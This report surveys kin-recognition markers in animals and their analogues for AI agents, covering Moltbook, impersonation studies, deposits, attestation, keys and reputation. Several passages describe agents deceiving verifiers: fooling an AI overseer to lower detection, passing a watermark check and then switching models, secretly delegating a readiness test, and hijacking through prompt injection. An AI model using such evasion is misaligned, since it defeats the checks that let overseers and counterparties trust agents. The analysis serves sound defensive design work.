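The probability of searching again (*α*) has to be high. In one example it was 0.999, so an animal with a very rare marker and almost no relatives nearby would move on an average of 999 times before giving up. It would lose nine times as much fitness through searching as through one act of helping. Even so, recognition remained stable under more than half of the conditions in which selective helping was beneficial. Scott and colleagues do not expect real animals to search this much. In the model, animals choose partners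 at random and often meet the same one twice, whereas a real bird could go straight to the places where its relatives live. Scott and colleagues suggest interpreting a high *α* as a high chance of eventually finding a match.

The main calculations also assume that groups are large enough for every marker to be present in each. In a small group, the only orange animal could search forever without finding a match. Simulations with small groups still tended to give the same results.

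Later work has supported this solution, though Scott took part in all of it. Scott (2024), in *Crozier's paradox and kin recognition*, compared the proposed solutions in simplified models and argued that only repeated meetings produce reliable and highly cooperative kin discrimination without restrictive assumptions. Scott, Wild and Gardner (2025), in *Kin-discriminating partner choice promotes the evolution of helping*, addressed the related question of whether recognising kin raises or lowers the total amount of helping. They concluded that it is more likely to raise the total than biologists had thought, provided that animals can choose whom they help. This work is all theoretical, and a field test would have to measure how many potential partners animals meet before they help one.

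### Selection from another source

Crozier's solution was that selection on a second function of the marker maintains its variety. If rare versions do better in that function, their advantage can offset the extra help that carriers of common versions receive. Rousset and Roze calculated that this outside selection must be stronger when helping benefits the pair more. Very effective helping might therefore spread at first and then destroy the variety it depends on.

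Mate choice could keep markers varied, since many animals avoid mates that resemble them. Holman, van Zweden and colleagues (2013), in *Crozier’s paradox revisited*, simulated 10,000 hermaphrodites over 50,000 generations, each with two copies of the marker gene. When animals helped only partners that matched at both copies, variety disappeared whenever helping spread, even if animals avoided similar mates. Variety and helping could persist together if dissimilar mates also had more offspring. But in most of these simulations the bonus was six offspring, compared with a benefit of four from one act of help, so the advantage of dissimilar mates had to be large.

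Rare markers did better when one shared copy was enough to receive help, because a rare allele usually occurs alongside a common one and its bearer receives the help that the common allele attracts. Marker variety could then remain fairly high without any bonus.

Real cases have been harder to find. Rousset and Roze cited a slime mould in which the gene for recognising kin seemed to be the mating-type gene or to lie close to it, but Holman and colleagues report that later research placed the two on different chromosomes. Some fungi offer better support, because the same genes affect both mating and fusion between individuals, and the DNA sequences of these genes suggest that selection has preserved their variety.

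Disease is the other leading candidate. Parasites evolve to infect common types of host, so a rare resistance allele protects its bearer. In *Host–parasite coevolution and the stability of genetic kin recognition*, Scott, Grafen and West (2023) modelled a marker that also affects resistance, using the same relatedness and benefit-to-cost ratio as in the example above. Without repeated searching, the marker kept its variety only if parasites adapted quickly and did moderate or severe harm. Parasites that adapt slowly keep attacking types that used to be common, so the currently common type can take over. Very harmful parasites can also make marker frequencies swing so far that markers disappear, unless the parasites adapt almost at once.

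Using a resistance gene as a marker can also lead to more infected animals, because helping favours common alleles and so reduces the variety that protects the population.

The researchers then let recognition evolve to use either the resistance gene or a second gene with no other function. Animals evolved to use whichever gene was more varied. With *α* at 0.99, recognition could begin with the resistance gene, which caused helping to spread. Rare versions of the second gene tended to occur together with the helping gene and spread with it, a process called hitchhiking. The second gene could then take over as the marker. Disease might therefore start a recognition system even if animals later stop recognising each other by resistance genes. Scott and colleagues also mention an experiment on house mice that altered the candidate markers while controlling for overall relatedness. The mice recognised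 kin by a protein in urine, not by the immune genes that biologists had suspected.

### Tunicates that fuse

Crozier wrote about marine invertebrates because some recognise their own kind very precisely. The sea anemone *Anthopleura elegantissima* lives in colonies of clones and stings members of other clones. In *Clone-specific cellular recognition in a sea anemone*, Lubbock (1980) touched its stinging organs with various tissues and showed that they could distinguish the clone's own tissue from that of other clones of the same species. Such precision requires a large variety of markers.

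The star tunicate, *Botryllus schlosseri*, lives on underwater surfaces as a colony of tiny animals connected by shared blood vessels. When two colonies grow into contact, they fuse if they have at least one allele in common at a single gene, and otherwise they reject each other. Holman and colleagues put the number of alleles at more than 100. If fusion is beneficial, Crozier's argument implies that this variety should have disappeared unless something else preserves it.

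Searching for partners is an unlikely explanation here because a colony fixed to a surface can hardly try many neighbours, though its larvae might do some searching before they settle. A direct test gave little support to mate choice. When researchers mixed eggs and sperm from colonies with known alleles, pairs with similar alleles produced as many offspring as pairs with dissimilar ones.

The best evidence for outside selection comes from laboratory crosses, where offspring with two different alleles did better than siblings with two identical ones. Rare alleles would benefit more from this effect because, with random mating, an allele at a frequency of 1% is paired with a different allele 99% of the time, compared with half the time for an allele at 50%. Nobody knew why the mixed offspring did better, and the cause may lie in neighbouring genes.

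Fusion is also dangerous, because one colony's reproductive cells can take over the other's reproductive organs. Holman and colleagues suggest that rare markers might be favoured because colonies carrying them fuse less often with colonies that are not their clones. But a takeover does not by itself make a shared marker rarer. If both partners carry the marker, one gains the reproduction that the other loses, so only the pair's total output matters. Rousset and Roze assume that every fusion changes this total by the same amount. Common markers are then favoured if fusion raises the total, and rare markers if fusion lowers it, though in that case colonies that never fuse do best of all.

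The problem could disappear if fusing with a clone and fusing with a stranger had opposite effects. If a fusion between clones is worth 2, one between strangers is worth −1, and a quarter of the neighbours a colony meets are clones, then bearers of a marker with frequency *x* gain 0.5 − 0.75*x* on average. Rare markers do better than common ones, and selective fusion beats never fusing as long as *x* is below two-thirds. Testing whether this happens in *Botryllus* would require measuring the combined reproductive success of fused clones and of fused strangers.

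### Argentine ants

*Botryllus* has kept its variety in recognition genes, but the Argentine ant, *Linepithema humile*, may have lost much of its own. Across large areas, workers from separate nests mix without fighting, forming what biologists call a supercolony. Holman and colleagues suggest that a loss of variety in these genes may explain how supercolonies arise.

The process would depend on how ants detect strangers. If they react to unfamiliar compounds but not to missing ones, as the carpenter ants did, workers should attack neighbours that carry an extra compound, but those neighbours should not attack them, because they detect nothing unfamiliar. Holman and colleagues cite evidence of this asymmetry in Argentine ants. Colonies with low genetic diversity attacked more diverse ones, which were less aggressive in return. If the attacks harm diverse colonies enough, genes for unusual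 compounds will become rarer until neighbours have little reason to fight.

Low diversity could also result from the ants' spread from South America to much of the world, because a few founders carry only part of a population's genetic variation. Neil Tsutsui and others favoured this explanation in 2000. Tatiana Giraud, Jes Pedersen and Laurent Keller objected in 2002 that ants in southern Europe had lost only a little variation in genes unrelated to recognition. They proposed that selection had removed rare recognition alleles after the ants arrived, which is much closer to Crozier's process. Supercolonies also exist in South America, so a loss of variation among founders cannot be the only way they form.

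Researchers disagree about whether selection generally works against rare markers in social insects. Francis Ratnieks argued in 1991 that colonies with rare markers may do better because they are better at spotting intruders. This could be true where colonies interact mainly by robbing each other. But if colonies with the same marker rob each other equally, the stolen food stays among colonies with that marker. A rare marker would then have an advantage only if raids also destroyed something, as they do when robbing kills a honeybee colony. Holman and colleagues consider the direction of selection unclear in most species.

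Argentine ants also depart from the models, in which helping declines after markers lose their variety. Workers in supercolonies still cooperate. Holman and colleagues think evolutionary constraints probably prevent ants from losing their cooperative traits. A worker whose body and behaviour are specialised for raising other ants' young may have few ways to cheat successfully.

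## What changes when the signaller can be copied

Every animal described so far has its own body. Two sea anemones of the same clone share their genes, but a rival can kill one and leave the other alive. AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, and they increasingly deal with one another. An operator can copy an agent completely, and the copy already has the original's marker, so it does not need to imitate it.

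### What the marker identifies

In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) separate four things that people tend to confuse: the trained model, the configuration that turns it into a particular agent, the process running on a machine, and the authority a person or organisation has delegated to the agent. A receiver deciding whether to trust an agent usually wants to know about one of these four.

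| What the marker identifies | What the receiver learns | What may still vary |
|---|---|---|
| The weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Which model it is dealing with | The agent's instructions and who wrote them |
| One running instance | That this is the same process as before | What the process will do next |
| The operator | Who is responsible for the agent | Which model is running, or whether a person is typing |
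| A disposition, such as cooperativeness | How the agent is likely to behave | Who runs it |

Proof of an agent's identity does not establish its disposition, which is closer to a quality than to an identity. Otsuka and colleagues stress that a credential can verify what an agent is but cannot guarantee how it will behave, because the same weights can produce different outputs even from the same input.

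Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026 only for AI agents, had a marker of the third kind. Owners verified their agents by posting on Twitter, which linked each agent to a Twitter account. Gizmodo reports that owners had verified just over 16,000 of more than 1.5 million agents. Such a post is good evidence of who controls an agent, but it would remain just as valid if the owner switched the agent to a different model the next day, ran ten copies under the same name, told it to swindle other agents, or wrote its posts personally.

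### What can be copied

A model's weights are a file, and anyone who has it can run as many copies as their computers allow. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of an instance without tying it to hardware. Companies keep the weights of many models secret, but a stranger can often pay to use the same model.

An agent's character and memories may be plain text. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), files such as SOUL.md and MEMORY.md determined what a Moltbook agent believed, how it wrote and what it carried over between sessions. *Autoreflection* (2026) quotes a post in which one agent, eudaemon_0, wrote that all of this material was in the open. Someone who copied the files and ran them on the same model would have much the same agent, including its style.

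A thief can copy a digital credential instantly, whereas a fairy-wren chick needs days to learn its password. The original stays in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. The security firm Wiz found about 1.5 million access tokens exposed in Moltbook's database. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes such a token as effectively an agent's proof of identity, because anyone who held it could act in the agent's name.

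Copying an agent's file does not multiply its hardware, money or reputation. Two copies running at full speed need twice the hardware. The same $100 cannot guarantee two promises at once, provided that somebody tracks which promises it backs. A new copy has no history in other people's records, although a copy with a stolen credential can take over the original's. These limits make attestation (a signed statement from hardware about the software it is running), stakes and reputation worth considering as markers for agents.

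### One body, one lifetime and slow change

Otsuka and colleagues contrast AI agents with human bodies, whose fingerprints and faces stay with one person. This report extends the contrast to wasps and cuckoos by inference from the biological models.

Those models treat the true bearer and the mimic as different individuals, so a receiver can hope to find some difference between them. A full copy of an agent has the same weights, instructions, memory and style as the original, and may differ only in where it runs and whom it works for. The receiver is therefore in the same position as one facing a perfect mimic, and sharper perception would not help it tell the copy from the original.

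An animal has only one body, so it also risks its future when it fakes a marker. Suppose acceptance is worth 10, receivers catch 99 of every 100 fakers, and an animal loses 12 if caught. An animal that fakes the marker then loses almost 12 on average. Now suppose an operator sends out 1,000 agents, which cost 0.02 each, and abandons those that are caught. The operator spends 20 and gains 100 from the ten that get through. Faking is now profitable, even though receivers detect it just as often. This works only if receivers cannot trace the agents back to the operator.

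*How online misinformation works* (Marsili, 2025) applies costly signalling theory, including the idea that sparrows punish misleading badges, to people on social media. It also discusses how anonymous and unaccountable sources change the incentives to be truthful. The paper is about people, so applying its argument to AI agents is a further inference.

Mimics in nature change slowly. Cuckoo finches take decades to alter their eggs, and their female lines cannot share improvements. Copies of an agent, however, can share whatever works. If a password has 16 equally likely versions, 16 copies can try one each, and the one that succeeds can tell the others. True bearers can change quickly too, because an operator who discovers that somebody has stolen a credential can issue a new one within minutes.

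### Imitating a friend

In text conversations, people often have only style and content to go on. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these are enough to identify a friend. In each round, a judge chatted for up to ten minutes with two players under false names, a person the judge knew and someone trying to impersonate that person. They discussed a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper roof, because personal questions would have made the task too easy. In ten groups of three people who knew each other well, judges picked the right player in 17 of 30 rounds, close to chance.

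The researchers then built an AI impersonator of their lead author. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model, his personality test results, a description of his writing style, a 2,400-word autobiography and a searchable archive of 434,085 messages he sent or received over ten years. They did not train the model further. Indexing the archive took about four hours, and each call to the model cost 3.9 cents.

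Twenty of the author's friends took part without knowing that one player was an AI. When the AI competed against another friend imitating the author, judges took the AI for the author in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed against the author himself, they chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds.

Neither result differs clearly from chance, but this does not prove that the friends were guessing. With only 20 rounds, their true rate of choosing the author over the AI could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. The author was also holding two chats at once, which may have made him less like himself. However, the model is now obsolete, and a newer one might do better.

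The results with human impersonators suggest that style was a weak marker in this setting even before AI. AI changes who can exploit it, because a program can work from an archive and a description instead of the years of acquaintance a friend needs to do a good impression, though in this case the target supplied both. Some judges noticed that the AI overdid its imitation, using too many emojis or a favourite phrase at the wrong moment. Wellyanto and colleagues also cite work in which similar systems failed to convince acquaintances but did far better with strangers, so a style that helps a friend recognise someone may be almost useless to a bank clerk.

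### Hidden differences

In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment on a simpler question, whether people can tell if a teammate is human. They put 786 participants into teams of three without telling them that AI might be present. Some teams included one or two AI agents. The teams spent ten minutes working by text chat on a task such as ranking items for survival in winter or inventing a film plot. Each participant then judged whether each teammate was human or AI, or answered "not sure".

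Participants labelled 32% of AI teammates and 28% of human teammates as AI. The gap was small enough to be due to chance, and neither the type of task nor participants' knowledge of AI made a clear difference.

The chats still contained enough information to distinguish the AI agents from the humans. Yan and colleagues trained a statistical model on features such as vocabulary and tone, then tested it on teams it had not seen. In teams with one AI, the model identified it 95% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The agents used a more varied vocabulary, a more positive tone and fewer function words (such as "the" and "of"). Participants instead relied on how fast, fluent and scripted their teammates seemed. They tended to suspect teammates who replied quickly, although across the whole sample slower replies were, if anything, a sign of AI.

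Like the scribbles on prinia eggs, these differences help only an observer who knows about them. The statistical model learned from chats whose writers were already known, which participants could not do. It might do worse against agents with different instructions. The researchers told their agents to use contractions and make occasional mistakes, but this did not hide them. An operator with access to the detector could keep revising the instructions until the detector failed.

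Both experiments were about AI passing as human. An agent's style should be even easier to imitate, because much of it comes from a text prompt that someone can copy, but neither experiment tested this.

### People posing as agents on Moltbook

People could pass as machines on Moltbook because, as Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports, the forum had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. Roytburg (2026), who covered the investigation for Fortune, adds that about 17,000 people controlled the forum's 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each.

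It is therefore well established that people could pose as agents. *When Agents Talk* reports that some people got around the forum's verification and used their access to post spam and hidden instructions to agents. It is much less clear how many did so.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate human involvement from the timing of posts. Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, software that typically wakes an agent every four hours or more to read the forum and perhaps post. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. A low score suggests that the agent was posting on a timer, while a high score suggests that a person kept prompting it at irregular times. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (scores above 1).

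These percentages do not show how many posts people wrote, since a person can prompt an agent and let it do the writing. A machine can also post irregularly. An agent that woke every four hours, with a 50% chance of posting each time, would score 0.71 and fall between the two classes. The forum also shut down for 44 hours during the two-week study. If the calculation included that gap, an agent that otherwise posted exactly every four hours would score just over 1 and count as human-influenced.

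Li's best evidence comes from the restart, when owners had to log their agents in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing. This fits the idea that people were closely involved with those accounts, but it does not show who had written their earlier posts.

Moltbook's test for AI also wrongly rejected an AI agent. *Autoreflection* reports that the forum briefly suspended eudaemon_0 for failing the test, although the agent had posted pairs of comments, each more than 500 characters long, within thousandths of a second of each other, faster than any human could type. Some agents may fail because they are well protected. For example, an agent designed to ignore instructions in forum posts could not answer a test delivered in a post.

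### Cover letters after ChatGPT

AI can also weaken signals of quality by removing the effort that made them informative. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send employers a price and a short written proposal. The applications date from January 2021 to July 2024, a period that includes ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The researchers used a language model to score how well proposals were tailored to the job, and used the time between a worker opening the advertisement and applying as a measure of effort.

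Before ChatGPT, tailoring a proposal better by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by $25.67. Workers who spent longer on their proposals tailored them better and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In applications from late March 2024 on, the same improvement was equivalent to a price cut of only $14.85, and tailoring no longer predicted a five-star result.

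Effort still predicted a good result almost as strongly as before, but employers could no longer infer effort from the text. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer were less well tailored on average.

The later sample of hired workers was much smaller, but still large enough to detect a relationship as strong as the earlier one. Other things may have changed between the two periods, but employers' response to tailoring began to fall after ChatGPT's release and fell further after the site introduced its AI tool in April 2023, so AI is the most likely cause.

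Galdin and Silbert base their argument on the economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling in job markets, so the connection with animal signals is again an inference. In their model, able workers need less effort to write a good proposal. They did not measure this difference directly, but it explains the pattern well. Once a tool makes writing a good proposal almost effortless for everyone, both true bearers and fakers gain by signalling, and the condition for honesty fails.

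In a simulation of the earlier market without written proposals, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Reputation was a poor substitute for the lost signal, because everything else employers could see about a worker, including past ratings, explained only about 3% of the variation in estimated ability. About 84% of the workers who applied after ChatGPT's release had never been hired on the site before, so they had no record to show.

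## Identity markers for AI agents compared

Once software could write a good job proposal, employers could no longer tell from the proposal how much effort a worker had made. One remedy is to require something that software cannot make easy to supply, such as computing time. Agents could also use deposits, attestation, private keys, reputation or a recognisable style. Each resembles one of the ways animal signals stay honest, but these resemblances are inferences from biology, not findings about agents.

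### Computing work and fees

Suppose a marketplace makes every new agent solve a puzzle that uses $5 worth of computing. This is the closest equivalent to waste in Zahavi's sense, but it doesn't separate honest agents from swindlers, just as an ornament that harms every male equally doesn't separate strong males from weak ones. Both kinds of agent spend the same $5, so if admission is worth the same to both, either both solve the puzzle or neither does.

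A marker that costs honest agents and swindlers the same can still separate them if honest agents get more use from it. Suppose an agent must solve a puzzle that costs $5 to get a name, and other agents shun a name after its first fraud. An honest agent that makes 1,000 deals under one name pays half a cent per deal, while a swindler pays $5 per fraud. The puzzle therefore deters frauds worth less than $5. Without the shunning, a swindler could also keep its name and spread the $5 over many frauds.

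*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) relies on a registration fee to stop attackers from creating identities in bulk. It describes the fee as prohibitively expensive for spammers, yet its threat model assumes that attackers can register valid identities at negligible cost. The actual price is somewhere in between. In *AgentDID*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) registered 100 agent identities on a test version of Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly), and estimated that each would cost $0.88 at average prices on the real network. A thousand would cost $880, which might deter a spammer but not somebody planning a $100,000 fraud.

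### Deposits

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that an agent deposit computing time and lose it only if it breaks a contract or fails to keep its certification. The deposit could equally be money. Either way, the loss depends on what the agent does, so swindlers can lose more than honest agents.

Suppose a swindler gains 100 if nobody detects the fraud and nothing otherwise, and the chance of detection is 0.2. The expected gain is 0.8 × 100 = 80. If the swindler also loses a deposit of *D* when detected, the expected loss is 0.2*D*, so the deposit must exceed 400 to make fraud unprofitable. It would have to exceed 500 if the swindler kept the 100 even after detection.

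The required deposit is even larger if a detected swindler forfeits only part of it. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system of government for agent economies, assumes that it would detect about 80% of frauds and confiscate a third of the deposit each time, so its deposits have to be about 3.8 times the gain from fraud. If only 20% of frauds were detected, and the swindler lost the gain on detection, confiscating a third of the deposit instead of all of it would raise the required deposit from 400 to 1,200.

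An honest agent gets its deposit back unless a judge penalises it by mistake. If that happens in 1% of deals, a deposit of 400 costs the agent 4 per deal on average. An honest agent that earns 10 per deal can afford this, but one that earns 3 will leave the market. The deposit separates honest agents from dishonest ones because the judge penalises 20% of frauds and only 1% of honest deals. If the judge penalised 20% of both, every agent would expect to lose 80 per deal, and the deposit would separate them no better than a fee.

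The size of the bond needed to deter a swindler therefore depends on how likely the overseer is to catch it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes that agents put a bond in escrow before taking on high-consequence tasks and forfeit it if an independent AI overseer finds that they acted maliciously or negligently. The money would go to the injured party or an insurance pool. If a swindler learned to fool this overseer and cut its chance of detection from 20% to 5%, the bond would have to exceed 1,900 to deter it.

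A deposit may also fail to deter fraud when many copies of an agent share it. Suppose an operator puts down a single deposit of 400 and sends out ten copies, each of which commits one fraud before anybody can react. Together the frauds gain 800 on average. If the chances of detection are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one copy is caught and the deposit is forfeited. The operator's expected loss is 357, which leaves an average net gain of 443.

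| Arrangement for ten copies | Total deposit needed to deter fraud |
|---|---|
| Each copy has its own deposit | 4,000 |
| One shared deposit, independent detection | 896 |
| One shared deposit, all copies detected or none | 4,000 |

The second row is low because one failure costs the operator the whole deposit. But copies of the same program probably use the same trick, so a judge that misses one may miss them all. In that case the third row applies, and sharing a deposit saves the operator nothing. A shared deposit also makes honest operators more vulnerable to the judge's mistakes. With ten honest copies and a deposit of 896, the chance of at least one wrongful penalty is nearly 10%, and the expected loss is 8.6 per copy instead of 4.

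One solution is to make the deposit grow with the business it covers. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a stake proportional to the value that customers entrust to an agent, so the stake doesn't depend on how many copies do the work. *AgentCity* instead suggests a registration stake of 10% of a project's value for each identity, so an attacker with ten identities would have to lock up the project's full value. However, a stake per identity wouldn't by itself stop several copies from working under the same one.

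Larger stakes also burden honest agents, which can't use the staked money for anything else. Gatta and colleagues include this loss in their model and note that it makes honest work less attractive. An honest newcomer with little money may be unable to afford a deposit that a rich swindler can easily pay.

### Hardware attestation

Attestation is the closest equivalent to an index signal, because a faker without the right hardware and software should not be able to produce it. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that phones already use such hardware to protect fingerprint checks and that cloud companies rent it out.

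1. The operator loads the agent's program into the protected area. Before the program starts, the hardware computes a *hash* of it, a short string of characters that would almost certainly be different if anybody had changed the program.
2. The receiver sends a random number, so that the agent cannot reuse an old answer.
3. The chip signs the hash and the number with a secret key that never leaves it.
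4. The receiver checks, using the manufacturer's public records, that the signature came from a genuine chip. It then compares the hash with that of the program it expects.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) lists other protections that such hardware can provide, including secure storage and protected input channels. Together they stop the machine's owner from reading the program's secrets or altering the program after the check. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) explains that an ordinary credential is not enough because an agent can present a valid one while running a compromised model on a tampered-with machine.

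The receiver still has to know what the hash stands for. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that if the code is secret, attestation shows that a particular program is running but not that it is trustworthy. One remedy is for an auditor to inspect the code privately and publish a report with the code's hash. The receiver can then match the running program to the report without seeing the code, but must trust the auditor.

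Attestation provides little information about an agent's behaviour, even when the code is public. Otsuka and colleagues give the example of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. The hardware still runs the hijacked agent correctly, because its code has not changed. Many agents also send their questions to a model on another company's computers. This suggests that attesting the agent's own program would not establish which model answered.

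Attestation is strong evidence of which program a signature comes from, but much weaker evidence of how that program behaves. A stag's roar has a similar limitation, because it indicates the length of his vocal tract more reliably than the size of his body.

A copy of an agent on an unprotected machine cannot produce a valid attestation statement, so an operator needs suitable hardware for every copy. But two copies on two genuine chips produce the same hash. Otsuka and colleagues therefore think that attestation raises the cost of cloning without proving that an agent is unique. To check whether it is dealing with the same copy as yesterday, a receiver must also recognise the individual chip or a key that never leaves it.

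### Private keys

An agent can also identify itself with a secret. The access tokens exposed at Moltbook resembled a fairy-wren's password, because an agent had to reveal its token to use it. A private key, however, stays secret when the agent uses it to sign a message. It is one of a pair of numbers, and the agent publishes the other, the public key. Only the private key can produce a signature that passes a check with the public key.

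In Xu and colleagues' system, the receiver first sends the agent a new random number. The agent signs a reply containing this number and the agent's credentials, which are signed statements from issuers such as auditors. The receiver looks up the agent's public key on a blockchain, then checks the signature, the number and the credentials. Each credential must come from an issuer the receiver trusts, name this agent and still be valid.

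An eavesdropper learns nothing useful from this exchange because the next receiver will send a different number. Trial and error is also hopeless because a key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, whereas a young cuckoo might hit on one of 16 begging calls.

The method proves that whoever answered had access to the private key. Ramil and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker without an agent's key has a negligible chance of passing as that agent. Their proof explicitly excludes attackers who have the key. The receiver then again faces a perfect mimic, and a longer key would not help, because a thief's signatures are as valid as the owner's.

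The owner may also share the key deliberately. Otsuka and colleagues describe an attack in which hundreds of copies present the same credential to inflate their numbers in a vote or a reputation system. Many organisations share keys without planning any such attack. In a 2026 industry survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared keys, and only 21.9% treated agents as having their own identities. If five agents share a key and one of them deletes a database, the key does not show which one did it.

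Hardware can prevent theft by keeping the key inside a chip, and some systems store keys in a separate vault so that the agent never holds them. Neither measure helps if an attacker hijacks the agent, since the agent can still use the chip or vault to sign. Owners might be less tempted to share a key if it controlled their deposit, because anyone who borrowed it could take the money. This is an inference from the incentives, and the deposit would not stop an owner from sharing the key with copies it controls.

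### Reputation and cheap names

Reputation can discipline AI agents that cheat, much as aggression disciplines wasps that bluff. Other agents remember who cheated and refuse to deal with them, but they can remember cheaters only by name. Gatta and colleagues build on earlier work about "cheap pseudonyms", including a 2001 paper by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, which emphasises that reputation disciplines people less when they can easily replace their names.

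In their model, an agent with a better and longer record attracts more business. In each period it can work honestly for a fee, or steal part of what customers have entrusted to it and start again from a worse position. Suppose customers entrust 1,000 to an agent that charges a 5% fee and could steal half. It would earn 50 by working honestly and get 500 by stealing, a short-run difference of 450. With twice as much business, the difference would be 900. A good reputation therefore increases the short-run gain from stealing as well as what the agent would lose by it.

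Now suppose a new name is free but attracts no business at first. A thief that changes its name gives up 50 per period until customers trust the new one, so theft pays unless earning that trust takes more than nine periods. Because names are free, customers could protect themselves by making every newcomer wait ten periods. But an honest newcomer would have to wait too, and would lose 500 in fees even if nobody ever steals.

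Copies may also defeat the waiting period. An operator could start twenty names at once, let them all build up a record, and switch to an unused one after each theft. This is an inference, and it is strongest if a name can build its record just by existing for long enough, because spare names then take almost no effort. If each name needs real customers, the operator has to find business for all twenty.

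Some of this can already be tested on a public reputation system for agents. ERC-8004 is a standard for open registries in which anyone can register an agent and others can rate it. It has run on Ethereum since January 2026 and on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, since February. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating up to 13 May, covering more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 ratings.

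| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Ratings cost little to post, and a few false ones can change an agent's score. If an agent has four ratings averaging 85 out of 100, two perfect ratings raise its average to 90. The median agent needed only one. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, but the registries did not enforce the 100-point scale, so a single rating of about −155,000 could have reduced that mean to zero. Owners are not allowed to rate their own agents, but they can get around this rule by opening a new account.

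Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as coordinated if their accounts' first funds could be traced to the same source. This test is imperfect because unrelated people may also get their first funds from the same place, so the true percentages could be lower. The findings that the ratings lack evidence and are cheap do not depend on this test. The standard warns against averaging all ratings and relies on others to build filters on top. The study shows that the raw scores are unreliable, but leaves open whether a good filter could make them reliable.

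The registries also make every agent's identity a token that its owner can transfer, which a wasp cannot do with her facial markings. A swindler could therefore presumably buy a respected name instead of earning one.

*AgentValve* (2026) limits false reviewers by counting only the trust that honest agents extend. If honest agents are willing to risk a total of 50 units on a group of newcomers, the group can add a thousand false members who all vouch for one another and still have only 50 units to draw on. The group could still gain more by deceiving an honest agent into extending more trust.

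### Behavioural style

An agent's habits may identify it the way markings identify a prinia's eggs. Ramil and colleagues propose a framework that records features such as how quickly an agent responds, how often it refuses requests and how large its trades are. If any feature strays too far from its usual value, the system raises an alarm, because somebody may have replaced the agent's model.

In a worked example from Ramil and colleagues, a trading agent usually takes 200 milliseconds to respond, with a standard deviation of 15. The system tolerates three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds, so a response time of 280 milliseconds sets off the alarm, while one of 230 does not. They say an impostor needs to keep every monitored feature within its tolerance, and they suggest making this harder by monitoring more features and setting the tolerances more carefully.

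But a stricter test also rejects more genuine bearers of the marker. If 20 features varied independently along bell curves, a tolerance of three standard deviations on each would cause a false alarm in about 5% of checks. Reducing the tolerance to two would raise the false alarm rate to 61%. An agent's behaviour can also change for innocent reasons, such as a busy network or an upgrade.

Unlike a cuckoo, an impostor can study its target first and adjust its imitation. Ramil and colleagues note that others can check an agent's performance figures only if the agent discloses them, and that competitors could use the figures to work out its strategy. The impersonation experiments also gave little reason to trust conversational style as a marker, and a full copy of an agent has the same style as the original.

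A watermark is a distinctive pattern in a model's choice of words that a program can detect but readers do not notice. In the version Xu and colleagues use, anybody can check for the pattern, but producing it requires a secret setting. An issuer sends an agent a new question and checks the answer for the watermark before certifying which model the agent uses. An agent could presumably pass by forwarding the question to the model it claims to use, then switch to a cheaper one.

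### What the current proposals assume and test

Most proposals combine several of these markers. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) ties an agent to its operator through biometric checks, such as fingerprints, and to its code through a *zero-knowledge proof*, which can show that a particular program ran without revealing the data it used. This is meant to stop people from operating the agent without authorisation or replacing its code. Its designers built and evaluated a working prototype. Keys can be copied, but a thief would still need the operator's body to pass the biometric check. The check identifies the operator, however, which implies that it cannot show whether an authorised operator has honest intentions.

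Ramil and colleagues combine a record of the agent's model, its behaviour, a private key and a signed link to a human owner. They assume that attackers can watch and reorder all network traffic but cannot forge signatures, and they leave out trusted hardware so that the system will work on any machine. The paper contains proofs and a worked example but no experiments. They also acknowledge that identifying an owner does not make the owner pay unless the owner has already put up collateral.

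Xu and colleagues assume that attackers may control any number of agents and the network, but that the people who set up identities and issue credentials do their jobs correctly. Their system also tests whether an agent is ready to work. The receiver might ask the agent to summarise a text, look up the date and compute a hash before a deadline. The procedure took about 13.5 seconds with one to 50 pairs of agents running it at once.

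Those experiments measured speed and cost, and included no attacker trying to get in. The accompanying proof covers false claims of readiness, but it defines readiness by what a receiver can observe, so an agent that secretly handed the test to a more capable agent would count as ready. This could satisfy a customer who only wants the work done, but not one who cares who sees their data.

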